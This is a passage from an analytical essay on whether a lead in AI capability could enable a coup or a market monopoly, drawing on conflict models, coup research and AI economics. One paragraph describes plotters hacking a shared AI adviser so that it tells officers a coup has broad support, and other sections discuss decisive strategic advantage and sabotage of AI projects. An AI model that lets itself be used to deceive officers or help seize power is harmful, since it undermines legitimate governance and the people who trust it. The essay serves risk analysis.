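| 0.5 | 59% | 361 | 31 months |
| 1 | 67% | 19 | 15 months |
| 2 | 80% | 4.4 | 8 months |
| 5 | 97% | 1.8 | 3 months |

The necessary lead would be three months with an exponent of 5 and more than a year with an exponent of 1, so a six-month lead would be enough only in the first case.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that in Tullock's formula a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other side commits. Real victors rarely get everything, because finding and extracting the spoils is costly even when nobody resists. Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two strengths:

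*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *B*))).

Under the difference formula with *k* = 0.04, a side that commits nothing against an opponent's 100 still keeps 1.8%. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides have full information, and the difference formula suited conflicts where the losers have refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted.

For AI, choosing between Hirshleifer's formula and Tullock's is partly a choice of units. Jia and Skaperdas point out that taking logarithms turns one formula into the other. On Epoch AI's capability index, 5 points correspond to roughly a doubling of task length, so with matching constants, applying Hirshleifer's formula to index points gives the same result as applying Tullock's to task lengths. If the exponent were 1, a 10-point lead, or a fourfold ratio of task lengths, would give the leader an 80% chance of winning.

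*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) also describes versions of the formula that favour the defender or allow a draw. If defending triples a side's weight in the formula, an attacker with twice the defender's strength wins only 40% of the time with an exponent of 1, but 91% of the time with an exponent of 5.

### Why nobody knows the exponent for AI

Rival groups with different AI systems have never fought for control of a state, so there are no data for estimating the exponent in Tullock's formula. Estimates vary even for ordinary wars. Fitting the formula to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe gives an exponent of about 0.7, while 188 observations from the Second World War give about 3.4. A side with twice its opponent's strength would win 62% of the time with the first exponent and 91% with the second. The comparison is rough because the older data measure strength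 by number of soldiers and the later data by estimated combat power.

Numerical advantage also explains only part of who wins. Jia and Skaperdas describe a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600. Increasing the attacker's numerical advantage by one, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, raised its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. Better leadership raised it by 45 points and better morale by 27, while better technology had no detectable effect. Historians rated these qualities after they knew who had won, which may have exaggerated the effect of leadership. The armies may also have differed much less in technology than an AI leader and its opponents would.

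Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the standard measure of relative military power, the capability ratio, on disputes between states. The ratio predicted outcomes barely better than random guessing. A measure they built from the same data with machine learning did far better, so the data contained useful information that the ratio had lost. A single index of AI capability may have the same weakness. Planners also can't rely on the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military analyst Stephen Biddle found that nobody had managed to confirm it with data.

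### What past coups required

Coups give more direct evidence about seizing a state. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of which succeeded. There were around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act only when their chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of one half therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and doesn't mean that any group of officers would have an even chance. The rate is highest for the people with the least firepower, perhaps because they wait for unusually good opportunities. If this is right, a large lead in AI would result in more attempts, but those attempts might not succeed more often than past ones did.

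The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, including seven in Ghana that he examined through interviews. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing. Plotters therefore have to convince the army that almost everyone already supports them. Some have done this by seizing the main radio station. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact", and that plotters of higher rank were more likely to succeed.

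For example, suppose plotters command ten of an army's 100 battalions. If the other officers expect the coup to fail, they oppose it and the plotters face 90 battalions, but if they expect it to succeed, they join and the plotters face none. Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1 would give the plotters a 10% chance in both cases, because they start with the same force.

Force still matters. *Coups and regimes* says that most research treats military power as the decisive factor, and a general with troops near the capital can make a claim of victory much more believable. In Capozza's model, influence comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra supporters without these add no influence.

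AI could help coup plotters most by changing what officers expect. Forethought suggests that people with much better hacking tools could break into military communications and make a coup's success look inevitable. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. This would take far less capability than defeating an army. It would also be fairly easy to prevent if officers could check with one another through a channel the plotters did not control.

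Past coups are a less reliable guide when the army is made up of robots. A robot that only follows orders would not switch sides if it expected the other side to win, so bluffing would be less useful and military strength would be more useful. The exponent might then be higher than it is for coups today.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers the largest possible lead, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence could gain this advantage if its AI improved so fast that the project finished before any rival had started.

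Many people found such a sudden jump unrealistic. In response, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue that one project might still gain this advantage if progress was gradual. A "soft takeoff" means something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 5 to 50 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, and an army with weapons 50 years ahead of its enemy's would have an enormous advantage.

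Kokotajlo later decided that one of the key arguments was seriously flawed and published an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The analogy also has weaknesses. Faster progress might let followers copy faster, shrinking a six-month lag to a few weeks. Advanced weapons also depend on the economy around them. Germany's 1939 army, sent back to 1910, would have lacked the trade and logistics it relied on.

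The lead required also depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy a rival's infrastructure with a cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have removed the threat of nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every missile submarine or building a defence that stopped every missile.

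The second level would be extremely hard to reach. In an interview Rodriguez conducted for 80,000 Hours, the guests argued that trying to dominate a nuclear power would be a massive gamble even with a 95% effective first strike, which would leave 20 of 400 warheads. AI also cannot help missiles reach command bunkers 700 metres underground, though a cyberattack might cut the bunkers off from the weapons. But the guests worried that very fast progress could leave a country vulnerable before it had time to adapt.

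### Automated research and the size of a lead

A lead of a few months could produce a much larger gap in capability if AI took over the work of AI researchers. Suppose the leader's progress becomes three times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level, and a follower six months behind gets the same speed-up at that level. In the six months before the follower reaches it, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 18. Both then advance at the faster rate, and the follower stays six months behind. But the leader's AI can now complete tasks 32 times as long as those the follower's AI can complete, compared with 3.2 times before the speed-up.

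| Speed-up from automated research | Lead, in months of progress at the old rate | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 9 | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | 18 | 32 |
| 10-fold | 60 | about 100,000 |

The last figure means little because it extrapolates the trend in task length too far. The table still shows that a government watching only the lag would miss the change, because the lag is six months in every row.

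Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system, if each copy were as good as a human expert and ran as efficiently as a human brain. In its view, a single project could then do more of the intellectual work of military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

That many researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their number. They would need chips to run their experiments as well as themselves, and weapons designers would need factories and test sites. In the extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms eventually stop helping the leader until it gets more computing power. New ideas may also get harder to find, which would make the speed-up fade.

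Followers might also be able to speed up their research before their own AI reaches the same level, by using models that the leader sells. If this doubled a follower's research speed, the follower would reach that level in three months instead of six. The leader would then be ahead by nine months of progress at the old rate, and the ratio of task lengths would be 5.7 instead of 32. To keep the larger advantage, the leader would have to withhold its best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for other reasons, and give up the revenue from selling them.

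### Theft, sabotage and deterrence

A rival that steals the leader's newest model catches up immediately, at least until the leader trains a better one. The larger the lead, the more the rival gains from the theft. But the rival still needs enough chips to run many copies of the model.

A rival could also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state that aggressively seeks AI dominance should expect others to sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' position. To keep this situation stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what happens inside them and agreeing in advance how each side would escalate.

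This works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. Satellites can show a new data centre, but not that the researchers inside have found a much better algorithm. In the threefold example, the leader's advantage in task length grows from 3.2-fold to 32-fold in six months without any new buildings.

Only states can respond in most of these ways. A parliament or an opposition party can't threaten to bomb a data centre, and has no nuclear weapons. A lead far too small to dominate another nuclear power might therefore be enough to overpower opponents at home.

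### Natural monopoly and lock-in

A market is a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several. Suppose each company must spend $10 billion a year to develop a frontier model, and serving all the customers costs another $5 billion in total, no matter how many companies share the work. If customers spend $20 billion a year, a single company earns $5 billion. Two companies that split the market equally each lose $2.5 billion, so one of them will probably leave.

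A growing market can support two companies. If sales rise to $40 billion and the cost of serving customers rises to $10 billion, each company can earn $5 billion. But they may spend the extra revenue trying to outdo each other on development, until the market can again support only one.

Falling costs also limit what the remaining company can charge. If a follower can reach last year's level for $1 billion and spends a quarter of its revenue on serving customers, it breaks even with less than $1.5 billion in sales. Even if only one developer remained at the frontier, customers satisfied with last year's level would not have to buy from it.

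Whether customers will accept a less capable model depends on the work. A trading firm may pay far more for a slightly better model, while a shop that uses AI to sort its emails will choose the cheapest model that does this reliably. The best model can therefore win nearly all the sales in one market and very few in another.

Some customers stay with a company even when its product is no longer the best. Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for a closed model, and an equally good open-weight model would cost 80% less. Switching would cost $2 million for rebuilding and retesting software and retraining staff. The business would need two and a half years of savings to recover that money, and it may not want to wait that long when models change every few months. If most customers are in this position, the company can keep its monopoly after losing its technical lead. AI that is good at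 rewriting software could weaken this lock-in by making it cheaper to switch.

### Prices, revenue and what investors expect

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less than closed models of equivalent intelligence, so customers of the closed models were paying 3.3 to 10 times as much. Lock-in could explain part of this premium, but buyers may also value reliability, technical support or legal guarantees. And if open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, some of the open-weight models that looked equivalent were probably worse in practice.

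The premium has not protected closed models from competition. One of the two studies, by Demirer and colleagues, found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities. Since 2023 the number of companies making open-weight models has also grown faster than the number making closed ones. Lock-in is probably stronger among large businesses with long contracts than in the marketplace studied, where users can easily switch models.

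Revenue is far more concentrated than technical ability. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together in October 2026, although the best Chinese models were only about eight months behind. We can treat this as a contest and work out the exponent in Tullock's formula, but the answer depends on what we count as strength:

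- If task length doubles every 3.6 months, an eight-month lag is a ratio of 4.7, and the exponent is 1.5.
- If task length doubles every seven months, the ratio is 2.2 and the exponent is 2.9.
- If strength means computing power, of which the United States has about seven times as much, the exponent is 1.2.

None of these is a real estimate, because revenue also depends on prices and on where each company can sell.

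A company can also have a large technical lead without earning monopoly profits. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both well ahead of open-weight developers but within about two months of each other, so customers who found one too expensive could switch to the other. Staying ahead is also expensive. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's revenue per employee in May was roughly $14 million, more than twice OpenAI's and higher than any large public technology company's, but a company may have to spend most of its revenue on the next model.

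Investors may value a company very highly even though its followers are only months behind. Suppose it earns a profit of *P* a year, the profit grows at a rate *g*, investors require a return *r*, and the chance of losing the profit for good is *h* a year. The company is then worth about

*V* = *P* / (*r* + *h* − *g*).

If a company earns $20 billion a year and investors require a 10% return and expect no growth, a value of $100 billion implies a 10% chance each year of losing the profit. If they expect 10% annual growth, the same value implies a 20% chance. A six-month lead that the company could not renew would justify a value of only about $10 billion. Investors who pay ten times that must expect the company either to renew its lead repeatedly or to keep its customers without one, and the share price doesn't show which they expect.

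Björkegren used bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025 to infer investors' expectations. Long-term US government bond yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the release of an open-weight one. How close the model was to the frontier made no clear difference. Investors may have been reacting to who would receive the gains from AI, but Björkegren acknowledges several other explanations, including coincidence. Technology companies' share prices would be better evidence of expected monopoly profits, but the effect on them was too noisy to measure with confidence.

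### Which claim has better support

The claim about monopoly has more evidence behind it than the claim about coups, because researchers can observe in thousands of transactions how relative capability affects who sells more. This evidence supports only a weaker claim than the thesis makes, since customers also respond to price, companies can keep customers who find it hard to switch, and several companies may share the lead.

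The claim about coups rests mainly on reasoning about future AI systems. That reasoning is plausible for a very large lead, especially over opponents within one country. But past coups have depended heavily on who held command and what people expected to happen, and the history of war gives little reason to think that a single ratio of the two sides' strength predicts the winner.

Researchers could measure the exponent for at least one kind of contest by having AI systems attack and defend the same computer network. They would give the attacker a model three, six or twelve months newer than the defender's and repeat each exercise many times. An attacker with twice the defender's strength should win 67% of the time if the exponent is 1 and 80% if it is 2. About 100 exercises would usually be enough to tell these apart. For coups, military exercises could test how many officers would act on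 a false report that the rest of the army had already changed sides, both when they can check the report independently and when they can't.

AI companies could give early warning that a lead is about to grow by reporting how much their newest internal models speed up their research. The most useful data on monopoly would come from the period after a follower matches the leader. If the leader quickly has to cut prices or loses customers, its profits depended on its technical lead, whereas steady prices and sales for a year or more would mean its profits depended on something else.
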